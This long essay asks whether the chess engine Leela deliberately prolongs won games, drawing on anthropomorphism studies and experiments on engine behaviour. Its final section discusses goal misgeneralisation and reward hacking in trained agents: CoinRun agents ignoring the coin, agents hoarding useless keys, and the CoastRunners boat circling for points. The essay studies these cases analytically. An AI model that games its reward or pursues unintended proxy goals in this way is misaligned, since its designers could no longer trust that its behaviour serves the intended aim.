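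An early version of this setting failed badly in January 2023, when Leela lost as Black to Cheese, a much weaker engine, in a TCEC game after giving away pawns and pieces for nothing. One forum user wrote that they would never have guessed Leela was playing Black. Plutie (2023), in *Cheese*, explained that the engines' ratings differed by 660 points and that Leela used 60% of that difference, or 396. The setting was still too strong. Leela estimated its chance of winning at 80% when the prepared opening moves ended, and its estimate was still 80% after several unsound sacrifices.

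The first estimate had some basis. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 660 points higher should score about 98% against the weaker one, and a player rated 396 points higher about 91%. But those figures are for whole games from a normal start, and they no longer apply once the stronger player has given away several pieces. Leela's adjustment did not account for this enough.

The developers then limited the rating difference Leela can use to 420 points, although Plutie thought the change would come too late for that tournament. Plutie doesn't say whether the limit applies before or after the reduction to 60%. It presumably applies before, since capping the reduced figure of 396 at 420 wouldn't have changed this game.

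In the same forum thread, H. G. Muller connected the loss to Leela's slow wins. He argued that Leela sacrificed material because it expected to win anyway, and that the same flaw makes it indecisive in won positions even without contempt. He wrote that an engine should always prefer a larger advantage to a smaller one, however weak the opponent is. Plutie disagreed about simple endings, where contempt makes no difference because the result is already certain.

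Muller's comparison is convincing for this game. Leela's estimate was about the same before and after it lost the pieces, so it had little reason to keep them. Moves can tie at 80% as well as at 100%, but these ties came from a serious misjudgment, since the position after the sacrifices was far from an 80% win for Leela. By the definitions used here, the Cheese game involves indifference caused by a bad estimate, which came from a faulty setting. It wasn't win-delaying play, because Leela never had a won position.

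Contempt comes closer to toying than anything else in these engines, because the engine chooses moves for a particular opponent. Muller thought that contempt should make an engine avoid simplifying an unwon position and "drag out the game", so that a weak opponent gets more chances to blunder. Prolonging the game would then serve a purpose, and to an observer it could look very much like toying.

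The engine would be prolonging the game in order to win, however. Once it had a certain win, it would gain nothing by giving the opponent more chances to blunder. But people who accuse an engine of toying mean that it prolongs the game after the win is secure. The setting also represents the opponent only by a rating difference, which doesn't include anything the opponent might feel. Cheese is a program, and Leela would presumably have made the same sacrifices against a stronger engine if someone had entered the wrong rating.

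The dates don't fit either, because Leela's slow wins over Chiron and Fire came years before the developers added this kind of contempt. Later versions also leave it off by default. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* describes a change in version 0.31 that keeps the network's original win, draw and loss estimates unless the user asks for an adjustment.

### Experiments that would separate the readings

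Some of these fixes would shorten games whichever of the four readings is correct. Stockfish, for example, will finish a won position quickly whether the network it took over from was indifferent, mistaken or toying with its opponent. A small bonus is a more useful test, because a researcher can vary its size and see how large it must be to change the engine's behaviour.

The best version of that test would also reverse the bonus. Researchers could start Leela from a few thousand positions that a tablebase confirms as won, and give it a bonus for shorter games in half the runs and an equal bonus for longer games in the others. If the engine is indifferent to game length, even a small bonus should shift its play in either direction. If it already favors long games, it should tend to keep playing them despite a small bonus for shorter ones, and should play them even without a bonus. The test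 would be fairly easy to run because the moves-left head already has code for the bonus, and only the sign would have to change.

The researchers would have to allow for Leela's prior, because a strong prior for shuffling could also outweigh a small bonus. Raising policy temperature, an existing Leela setting, makes the priors more equal. If one move starts with a prior of 0.60 and another with 0.05, doubling the temperature reduces the ratio between them from 12:1 to about 3.5:1. If that change alone made the wins much shorter, the prior had been breaking the ties. If it didn't, and the scores were nearly equal, the indifference explanation would have to account for the delay in some other way.

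Ruoss and colleagues' network would allow a cleaner experiment because it learned only from its labels. Researchers could train three copies, one with the original labels, one with slightly higher labels for shorter mates and one with slightly higher labels for longer mates. They would need finer bins near 100% to preserve the differences. If tied labels cause the delays, the second copy should finish won games fastest and the third slowest. The third copy would give researchers a known example of a network that aims to prolong won games, which they could compare with Leela.

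Researchers could use the contempt setting to test whether delay depends on the opponent. Leela would play out the same tablebase wins against the same defender, but in some games the setting would treat the defender as 400 points weaker. In an ending that is already certain, this should leave the scores almost unchanged, as Plutie argued, so if indifference explains the delay, the wins should be the same length. If Leela toys with weak opponents for its own sake, it should take longer to win when the defender is set as weaker.

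None of the changes made so far was designed to penalize delay. One way to do this would be to give the game a 1% chance of ending in a draw after each move. For a player who is certain to win, this has the same effect as a discount of 0.99, so an engine trained under the rule should learn to win quickly. If it still chose slow wins when its own evaluations showed that they lowered its expected score, and neither its prior nor its search could explain the choice, that would be the first serious evidence for the toying reading.

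## Why people see enjoyment or cruelty

Spectators called Leela a troll without waiting for tests like these. They had seen similar behaviour in people. A strong player who drags out a won game often does so to make a point, as Nakamura did when he underpromoted against an engine that would not resign. In 2012 Magnus Carlsen, then the top-ranked player in the world, said he enjoys seeing an opponent he has outsmarted "really suffering", according to CBS News' *World's #1 chess master relishes his enemy's suffering*. Bobby Fischer had similarly said "I like to beat another man" in a 1972 interview reprinted in CBS News' *From the archives*.

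Neither of them said that Carlsen prolongs won games for pleasure. He is known for long games, but mostly in positions that other top players would accept as drawn. A review in the London Review of Books describes how he once turned down a quick draw with Nakamura and played on for five hours, only to draw anyway.

Even experts can misjudge a player's motives. In the last classical game of the 2018 world championship, Carlsen offered a draw while he had the better position. The grandmaster Anish Giri thought it was "some sort of a nervous breakdown", and Garry Kasparov tweeted that Carlsen had lost his nerve. But a draw meant a tiebreak in rapid chess, where Carlsen ranked first in the world and his opponent, Fabiano Caruana, ranked eighth. Carlsen won three rapid games in a row. Most spectators know far less about Leela than Giri knew about Carlsen, so they could easily misread its play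 too.

### A triangle that bullies

People also see motives in things much simpler than a chess engine. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They made the film by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures.

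They asked the first group, 34 women, only to write down what happened in the film. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The others all described the shapes as living beings, usually people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story.

The researchers told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each one was. All but one described the large triangle with words such as aggressive, mean or bullying. When asked what it did in the house with the disc, 27 gave answers such as chasing, cornering or trying "to torture" the disc.

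The experiment shows which movements suggest bullying. Heider and Simmel thought the large triangle came across as a bully because it kept hitting the small one until it was stuck against a wall. These answers don't show that anyone believed a triangle could be cruel, because the second group had instructions to see people and the film's makers had planned it as a series of fights and chases.

A chess ending can look much the same. To mate with a king and queen, a player has to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board and leave it no safe square. Even the fastest win looks like a large piece cornering a helpless one, and spectators watch this for longer when the win is slow.

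Heider and Simmel also showed the film backwards to 44 other students. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, a prisoner escaped his executioner, and in another, parents quarrelled over a child. So people readily see somebody acting even when they disagree about the motive. Leela's spectators disagreed in a similar way over the years, seeing a troll, a torturer, a drunkard or a joker in its slow or wasteful wins.

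*Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* replicated the basic finding about 75 years later with 32 new videos and 66 participants. Some people gave many more social descriptions than others, and some videos prompted more of them. These differences may partly explain why one forum user sees torture where another sees a program with no incentive to win quickly.

What shapes are called also affects how much intention people see in their movement. In earlier studies, ordinary adults gave randomly moving shapes average intention scores between 0.12 and 0.47. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* used stick figures or referred to triangles as people, and its averages for random movement were between 1.20 and 1.48, or between 0.69 and 1.31 after statistical adjustment. Because the comparison is across studies, the labels may not account for the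 whole difference.

Chess has many human labels. Its pieces include kings, queens and knights, and many players call the engine Leela "she". Researchers could test whether a human name changes how people interpret an engine's play by showing them the same slow win under either the name Leela or a version number, then asking what the engine was trying to do.

### Why an odd move suggests a mind

In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed three factors that affect how likely people are to attribute human qualities to something. The first is how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply. The second is the wish to understand and predict what the thing will do, which they call effectance motivation. The third is the wish for company.

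All three could affect a chess audience, but probably not equally. Most spectators know what it is like to toy with a beaten opponent, and few know how a tree search chooses among tied moves, so the human explanation comes to mind first. They also want to understand the game, which is hard when an engine suddenly gives away a queen. The wish for company may matter for someone who plays a program alone every night, but it explains less about a crowd watching two engines play.

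Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested the second factor. They first asked 49 students about their own computers. Those whose computers went wrong more often were more likely to say that the machine seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). In another group of 63, the correlation between how often a computer went wrong and how much it seemed to have beliefs and desires was 0.34. Unreliable computers may differ from reliable ones in other ways, so the researchers then varied predictability themselves.

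In one experiment, 32 people read about 30 gadgets and rated whether each had a mind, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The researchers told them to answer literally. One gadget was an alarm clock that runs away from its owner or jumps on top of them when they press snooze. In one version of the description, the owner could program which it did. In the other, its response was unpredictable.

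In a second experiment, 55 museum visitors asked a robot ten yes-or-no questions. The robot answered at random regardless of the question, with either an even split of yes and no or eight answers of one kind. In a third, 63 people watched videos of a robot, and some earned a dollar each time they correctly predicted what it would do next.

| Experiment | Average mind rating | Comparison | Scale |
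|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable gadgets | 2.02 | 1.69 for predictable gadgets | 1 to 7 |
| Robot with evenly split answers | 1.87 | 1.57 for mostly yes, 1.26 for mostly no | 1 to 5 |
| Robot whose actions people were paid to predict | 2.20 | 1.65 without prediction or payment | 1 to 7 |

The differences are all in the direction the theory predicts, although the gap between the evenly split robot and the one that mostly said yes was too small to be reliable on its own. The ratings are also low, with even an unpredictable gadget scoring only about one point above "not at all" on a seven-point scale. So these experiments explain why an odd move makes people somewhat more inclined to see a mind, but not why anyone would be convinced that an engine is cruel.

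Many people who write that Leela is trolling are probably joking. To test whether such language can be more than a figure of speech, Waytz and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 volunteers while they rated gadgets. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which people use when they think about other minds. This suggests that the ratings were not just metaphor, but the researchers acknowledge that the region also has other functions, such as processing rewards and prediction errors.

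A strong engine that plays a strange move meets both conditions in these experiments. The engine is hard to predict, and chess spectators are always trying to guess the next move. They have less to explain when an engine wins in an ordinary way.

In their last experiment, Waytz and colleagues had 42 people each write about a dog, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes, describing two in human terms and two objectively. People then rated the things they had described in human terms as more understandable and predictable, but the ratings didn't measure how well they could predict them. Someone who decides that Leela is toying with its opponent may likewise feel that the moves make sense without being any better at guessing the next one.

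### Seeing a planner and seeing someone who enjoys it

Seeing an engine as toying with its opponent means attributing both planning and pleasure to it, and people may judge these separately. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 completed online surveys. Each survey asked people to compare 13 characters, in all 78 possible pairs, on one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or planning.

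The answers fell along two dimensions, which the researchers called experience and agency. According to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*, experience covers hunger, fear, pain, rage, desire, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency covers self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication, thought and recognising emotions.

Spectators have plenty of reasons to see agency in a strong engine, which appears to plan 20 moves ahead and to remember every detail of the position. Neither ability is a sign of joy. A deliberate tormentor, however, has to plan the torment, recognise the victim's distress and enjoy it. Spectators can at least infer the planning from good moves, and they may then assume the other two from what they know about human players.

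Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) say in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that it is premature to conclude that people divide mental life into these two parts. In the original survey, people compared characters, such as a robot and an infant. The two dimensions might therefore describe how people tell characters apart rather than which capacities they think belong together. If so, the survey can't show whether someone who thinks Leela can plan would also expect it to feel joy.

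This division also differs from the first section's distinction between an aim and a feeling. Desire counts as experience in the survey, so the ordinary remark that an engine "wants to win" uses a word from the emotional side. A listener could easily take it to mean more than the speaker intended.

### When a slip looks deep

An engine's reputation can make its mistakes look deliberate. In the first game of Kasparov's 1997 match against IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, the computer made a baffling rook move in a lost position and resigned a turn later. Kasparov and his team reportedly concluded that it had looked far enough ahead to calculate that the more natural move also lost. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had left the program unable to choose, so it had picked a move at random.

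Campbell was well placed to know about the bug, though he was speaking long after the match. The account of what Kasparov thought comes from Kasparov's own camp. Silver suggests that the move unnerved him and contributed to his defeat, but this is much harder to establish, since many other things happened over the remaining five games. The safest conclusion is that a strong player could mistake a random move for deep calculation, without supposing that Deep Blue was enjoying itself. Joe Hoane, its principal software engineer, said that it played "through sheer speed of calculation".

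People make the same mistake about each other. In an interview published by McGourty (2021), an amateur recalls playing Carlsen, who was blindfolded and facing four opponents at once. Carlsen left a rook where the amateur could take it, and the amateur first thought Carlsen must be doing something really deep. The reply was that when a very strong player seems to have missed something obvious, surprisingly often they really have missed it.

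Deep Blue's move and Carlsen's rook were both errors, while Leela's slow play often doesn't hurt its chances of winning. But in all three cases, spectators assume that a strong player must have a reason for every move. If a move doesn't help the player win, they look for a hidden plan. If they can't imagine one, teasing is an obvious next guess.

In *On game psychology*, Gluskin (2009) describes a chess program as nervous and even depressed. He normally lost eight to ten games against KChess Elite 4 for every one he won. He then began games by moving his knights out and back, which gave the program several free moves. It rushed its pieces forward, attacked too early and played badly for a long time afterwards. Gluskin reports that his results became almost equal to the program's.

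Gluskin uses "nervousness" to mean reckless play against an opponent that seems weak, and "depression" to mean the long spell of poor play after an unusual start. Calling a program "depressed" in this sense amounts to predicting that it won't recover quickly. But Gluskin also suggests a more ordinary cause, that the start takes the program out of its library of prepared openings and leaves its pieces badly coordinated. With this explanation, we can predict the same poor play and also know how to produce it, so the word "depressed" adds only a suggestion of sadness.

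### Playing against the odds bots

Most people who write about Leela's slow wins only watched them. Since about 2024, many more players have faced versions of Leela that start without a piece and still beat them. Chess players call this handicap "odds", so LeelaQueenOdds plays without its queen and LeelaKnightOdds without a knight. Lichess had at least five of these bots by March 2026, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026). The Spectator reports that LeelaKnightOdds beat Nakamura 14–2 in a series of fast games in 2025.

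ArnieChipmunk, a titled player who wrote *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*, complained that the queen-odds bot played "as if it was trained to annoy us on purpose". It chose ridiculous openings, retreated its pieces to avoid exchanges and gave up even more material. He then played the version that starts without a knight almost a thousand times, scored barely 1%, and came to hate Leela, chess and himself.

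His complaint is close to the truth about the training but wrong about its purpose. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the strategy with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but also can't take advantage of an opponent who always plays rock. An ordinary engine searches for moves that hold up against the best defence, whereas the odds bots search for moves that work against humans. They therefore avoid exchanges and steer towards positions that people rarely study, even when a perfect opponent could punish them.

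The bots therefore do select moves that lead human opponents to make mistakes and lose. This goes beyond the contempt setting, which represents an opponent only by a difference in rating. Annoyance is a side effect, or at most a way to cause the mistakes. The odds games also differ as evidence from Leela's slow wins, because the bot starts far behind and has good reason to complicate the game.

Players often don't know how the bots work when they form their first impressions. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) quotes a forum user who had thought the bots were simply very powerful engines playing with a handicap, and hadn't realized that their networks were specifically designed to exploit human weaknesses. Even the author who explains this design with rock-paper-scissors writes that "Leela knows" which positions make people uncomfortable and drags them there. That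 description is easy to follow and roughly right about what to expect, but the training explains the same choices without any knowledge of discomfort.

Some players explain the experience by their own state of mind, not by cruelty in the engine. Järviniemi's 2025 account, which the *‘AI chess’ directory* lists under a title about the bot's addictiveness, compares playing LeelaQueenOdds to gambling. Järviniemi kept feeling one silly mistake away from winning, despite having just lost ten games to such mistakes. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says that playing Leela "feels like playing chess while tired".

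Losing may still make a cruel opponent easier to imagine. Waytz and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to blame an intentional agent for bad or unexpected events. They also cite one in which people saw more intention in moving marbles when they had no control over them. A player who is losing despite being a queen ahead has a bad, unexpected result and very little control.

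Strong players also compare engines to people they admire. Grandmaster Andrew Tang scored 4 points in 44 games against an early version of Leela. He says in Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* that after an unexpected knight sacrifice he understood why another player had said it "felt like playing Tal", the former world champion famous for his attacks. The comparison helps other players expect sacrifices, even if they don't think Leela shares Tal's love of them.

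### Does "toying" predict the next move?

People would probably see a motive in these games whether or not one was there, just as they see anger in cardboard triangles as well as in angry humans. Their impression is therefore weak evidence that Leela toys with its opponents, though it could still be correct.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of talking about machines in this way. To predict a chess program's moves, we can assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, then ask what a sensible player would do. This is usually far easier than working from its code or the physics of its circuits. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance and argued that we are entitled to use it if it reliably predicts the program's moves.

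Gray and colleagues summarise Dennett as saying that every mind is defined "in the eye of the beholder". Their summary leaves out an important condition, which is that the beholder's predictions have to succeed. Someone who says a program wants to lose will soon be wrong about its moves. We can test "it is toying with me" in the same way, by checking whether it leads to correct predictions of the program's moves.

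Spectators can predict many of Leela's moves by assuming that it wants to win. They can expect it to take an undefended queen and avoid checkmate, and such predictions are rarely wrong for a strong engine. But wanting to win doesn't imply wanting to win quickly. Spectators tend to assume that Leela wants both, and when it doesn't win quickly, they explain this by adding a wish to torment the loser. It would be simpler to drop the assumption about speed.

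Suppose a position has 30 winning moves, one of which is mate. If the engine scores all 30 the same and picks arbitrarily, each has about a 3.3% chance of being played. If the engine is toying with its opponent and avoids only the mate, each of the other 29 has about a 3.4% chance. A single non-mating move is therefore very weak evidence of toying. Even 20 such turns without a mate would be only about twice as likely if the engine were toying as if it were choosing arbitrarily.

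The indifference explanation is much stronger if it also includes how engines break ties. According to Cohen's *How To Use AI To Get Better At Chess*, when all the moves in a dead-drawn position turn out to be equal, engines play the one that looked best before the search was deep enough to show this. If engines do the same in won positions, anyone with a copy of the engine could use the top move from a short search to predict the result of the full search.

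If this favourite is right on half the turns, we would give it a 50% chance and divide the rest among the other 29 moves. Over 20 turns without a mate, that forecast would give the moves played a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than the toying forecast would. The 50% is only an illustration, but even a modest ability to predict the move would improve the forecast far more than knowing that the engine won't mate.

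A defender of the toying reading could fairly use the same short search and simply rule out mate, but then nearly all of the prediction would come from the search. Assuming a wish to toy would improve the prediction only if mate otherwise had a real chance of being played each turn. In the earlier example, where the mating move got 40 of 800 visits, an engine that always plays the most visited move would pass over mate every turn, even with no wish to toy.

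In the Chiron game, the tablebase explanation limits which pieces we should expect Leela to give away and when, while the toying reading would fit almost any sacrifice that didn't risk the win.

The toying reading would pass Dennett's test only if it predicted something that the scores and the tie-breaking rule don't. For example, when two moves have the same score and prior, Leela might keep choosing the one that leads to the longer game. That would justify saying that Leela aims at long games, but not that it enjoys them.

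ArnieChipmunk's eventual win shows how useful a good prediction can be. He noticed that the knight-odds bot kept following the same plan in one ending, though it wasn't the best defence according to Stockfish. So he resigned most games early, waited for that ending to come up again, and played it a little better each time. Eventually the bot repeated its plan and he checkmated it.

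## What delayed wins show about goals formed in training

ArnieChipmunk had found a habit, and nobody would infer from it that the bot had a goal of losing that way. With Leela's slow wins, people take the step from habit to goal much more readily. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Leela regularly puts off wins.
2. The reward in training didn't pay Leela for putting off wins.
3. So training must have given Leela a goal of its own, to prolong games.

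The argument about Leela fails even if Leela delays wins as often as forum users say. AI safety researchers still have good reason to take arguments like this seriously, because some trained agents pursue goals their designers never intended.

### Equal rewards leave the choice open

Training can separate two behaviours only if they lead to different rewards. A mate in 3 and a mate in 20 both earn +1, so the reward doesn't directly favour either. Leela was neither rewarded nor penalised for delay, but it still had to win in some number of moves. Its slow wins may reflect a preference for delay, or it may simply have learned to win that way first.

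Several things can determine an engine's habit when the reward doesn't. A network starts with random weights, so it has arbitrary preferences before it learns anything. Chance events in self-play affect which positions it learns from, and search settings affect how much its early preferences count.

Most endgame positions come up too rarely in training, if at all, for the random noise that AlphaZero adds to its priors to even out the network's preferences between tied moves. These preferences carry over from similar positions, including some where the preferred move really was best. A network that has learned to bring its knights towards the enemy king, for example, may keep moving a knight around when almost any move would win.

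Researchers could test how much of this delay is chance by training several copies of an engine from different random starting weights. If one copy shuffled its rook while another mated promptly, we would have little reason to look for a common goal. If every copy prolonged won games more than an arbitrary choice of moves would, the cause would be systematic, though it might still be the network's design or a side effect of caution.

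### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inferring a reward from behaviour, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning, runs into a similar problem. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal, and found that a key difficulty is that there are so many. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because then no choice is worse than any other.

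More observation doesn't necessarily help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that two rewards can lead to exactly the same expert behaviour, and then no number of demonstrations can tell them apart. One way to build such a pair is potential shaping, which turns a reward R₁ into a new reward R₂:

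R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the move that leads from position s to position s′, γ is the discount factor, and Φ assigns each position a number, which must be 0 once the game is over. Potential shaping never changes which behaviour is optimal.

We can use it to build a reward that seems to favor long games. Let Φ be 0.01 times the number of moves the player has made so far, with no discounting. Every ordinary move then earns 0.01. A mating move after n earlier moves earns 1 − 0.01n, because Φ drops back to 0 when the game ends. The total for a win is 1, however long it takes. An engine trained on this reward would get a small reward for every extra move and lose all of it at mate, so its best moves would be the same as under the plain reward.

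If the engine could keep those rewards, it would do best by choosing the longest safe win. Slow wins fit that reward scheme and the plain one equally well, since every safe win is optimal under the plain one. Slow wins are therefore not evidence against indifference to game length, though quick wins would be evidence against a preference for long games.

According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell chose among candidate rewards partly by simplicity, preferring those that are non-zero in only a few states. This rule of thumb favours the plain reward for winning, which is zero until the game ends. They acknowledged that other rules might also be useful.

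A better approach is to change the conditions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, studies agents that also earn a bonus for keeping their choices somewhat random. For these agents, behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. AlphaZero's reward has no such bonus, so the result doesn't apply to it directly, but it does suggest watching the same engine in games that penalise delay to different degrees.

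### Telling a habit from a goal

An agent with a goal should be willing to give up other things to achieve it, find new ways to achieve it, and keep pursuing it when conditions change, whereas an agent acting out of habit may do none of these.

In 2018, Leela sometimes drew or lost games by putting off wins. When it gave away pieces to reach a tablebase win, it estimated that each sacrifice improved its expected result. A loss caused by a mistaken estimate doesn't show that the engine valued delay. Stronger evidence would be Leela playing a slow move when its own evaluation rated a quick win clearly higher.

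Leela has also delayed wins in many different ways. This variety could come from a single goal of toying with the opponent, but arbitrary choice would also produce it if most winning moves put off mate. Removing the wandering knight from Tanseco's game wouldn't show which explanation is right, because an engine choosing arbitrarily among winning moves could also waste time with another piece.

A fairer test would use positions with about as many quick wins as slow ones and give all the winning moves equal priors. An engine indifferent to game length should then start a quick win about half the time, while one that has a goal of prolonging the game should do so much less often.

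Researchers could also start from won positions in which the fifty-move count is close to its limit. An engine with a strong preference for long games might delay too long and draw. If it won promptly, this would rule out a strong preference, but not a weak one that only affects its choice between moves it rates as equally good.

### The agents that ran past the coin

Training does sometimes produce an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning agents. In goal misgeneralisation, a trained agent competently pursues, in new situations, an aim that merely coincided with the reward during training.

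Their best-known example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as competently as before.

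The game generates new levels, so the agent had to find its way through places it hadn't seen, which takes much more than a habit of pressing the same buttons. The agent also gave up the only thing the reward counted. The result was consistent when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable to find out what the agent was aiming for. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right through it every time. A second component of the agent, the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come. This estimate was highest just before the wall, so the agent kept running right even when the critic's estimates favoured stopping.

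Counting how often an agent does something can be misleading without a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, an agent that treats the coin as invisible, because an agent heading for the end of a level sometimes hits the coin by accident. Counts of delayed wins also need a baseline, because an agent may delay a win by accident.

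The agents' mistake depended on how much their training varied. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

In CoinRun, the agent got no reward for running right as such, but running right led to the coin on every training level. Training therefore strengthened the behaviour even though the designers wanted something else. CoinRun may look like support for the argument about Leela, but prolonging a won chess game has no such advantage over finishing it, because both lead to the same +1. The second step of the argument rules out only a direct reward for delay, and it would also need to address whether delay went together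 with reward more often than the alternatives did.

The same researchers trained an agent in a game where it had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it had already collected.

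### The boat that circled for points

The boat in the racing game CoastRunners is another famous case of an agent that didn't finish. According to OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course. Most people nonetheless assume the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats. An agent that OpenAI trained on the score found an isolated lagoon and circled there, hitting targets as they reappeared. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) describes the boat crashing, catching fire and going the wrong way, while still scoring about 20% more than human players.

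The targets in CoastRunners gave points again on every lap, so the boat scored more by circling than by finishing. A spectator who didn't know about the targets could easily think it was showing off. Google DeepMind (2020) explains that extra rewards along the way can change the optimal behaviour if they aren't potential-based. With potential-based rewards and no discount, a boat that completed a circle would return to the same value of the potential Φ, so its gains and losses along the circle would cancel out.

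Langosco and colleagues distinguish a badly chosen reward from goal misgeneralisation by the agent's score. An agent with a badly chosen reward scores highly while doing something its designers didn't want, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly. A slow win that never puts the result at risk fits neither description, since the engine gets the full reward and would have got the same for a quick win.

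### Measuring how goal-directed an engine is

Dennett's test asks whether assuming a goal helps us predict what a system will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a single choice among k options, with the goal written as a utility for each outcome, it is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(choice) − log(1/k)]

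The formula averages over the real agent's choices. π_β is the probability that an imaginary agent with the goal would make the same choice. The imaginary agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × utility), so β sets how consistently it pursues the goal, and the formula uses the β that best predicts the real agent. The score is the improvement in prediction over random guessing.

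In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 for wanting cheese. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

We can apply the measure to an engine that is indifferent among winning moves. Suppose a position has 40 legal moves, 30 of which win, and one of those gives mate.

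| How the engine chooses | Score for prolonging the won game, counting all 40 moves | Same score, counting only the 30 winning moves |
|---|---|---|
| At random among the winning moves | 0.21 | 0 |
| At random among the winning moves, but never the mate | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Always the same winning knight move, which isn't mate | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The indifferent engine scores 0.21 for prolonging the game, although it has no such goal. It avoids losing moves, and nearly all the moves that remain happen to prolong the game. It scores 0.29 for winning. When we compare only winning moves, its score for prolonging the game falls to 0, as it should for a random choice.

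Ending a game early is much better evidence of an aim than prolonging it. An engine that always mated would score 3.40 for aiming to end the game, because only one winning move in 30 gives mate. An engine that deliberately avoids mate scores only 0.03 more than the indifferent one, so a single slow move is weak evidence that an engine is avoiding mate.

The table also shows that, in a single position, this score can't distinguish a habit from a goal. The engine that always plays the same knight move gets the same score as the one that avoids mate. If we measured it against the goal of playing that move, it would get the maximum of 3.40. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any agent whose actions are fully predictable looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. It's therefore better to measure an agent against outcomes it could reach in several ways.

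A similar effect appeared in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal area. When the area grew from one square to four, the agent's score for reaching it fell, because more ways of behaving now succeeded. But the agent went to the nearest squares, so it still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching just those squares. A chess engine that is free to win in any way, but always wins in the same way, could look as if that kind of win were its goal.

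A low score is also weak evidence that an agent has no goal, since the researchers may have measured the wrong outcome. A score from one set of situations may not hold in another, so researchers would still need to test the agent under different conditions, as Langosco and colleagues did.

Langosco and colleagues used a related test in their own grid world, comparing how well a goal predicts an agent's path with how well a fixed rule for choosing steps predicts it. An agent that reliably went to where its target used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost when it started somewhere else. An engine's delays would be more convincing evidence of a goal if a similar test showed that a goal predicts them better than indifference among winning moves does.

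### What researchers have found inside Leela

Researchers can also look for goals in the network itself. An engine that aimed at long games would need some way to tell which moves lead to them, and looking ahead would help. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether Leela's network looks ahead by itself, without the engine's usual search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that had a single winning line and that Leela's network solved but a weaker network did not.

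They first copied small parts of the network's internal activity from a slightly altered position into the original one. The activity on one square, where the player's next move would land after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect. Changing it in one of the later layers had an average effect large enough to lower the network's probability for the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Changing the most important unrelated square had less than a third of that effect on the log odds.

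They also found a component that carries information from the square of that later move back to the square of the first one. In over 10% of puzzles, removing a single number from this component, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, lowered the probability from 50% to 18%, or by an equivalent amount.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict the square of the later move from the network's internal activity. It was 92% accurate. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random weights, so the information came mostly from Leela's training and not from the probe.

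The 92% figure applies only to difficult puzzles with one best line, all of which Leela's network had solved. The network may not look ahead in the same way in a won ending with 30 winning moves. Jenner and colleagues also didn't work out the exact method the network uses.

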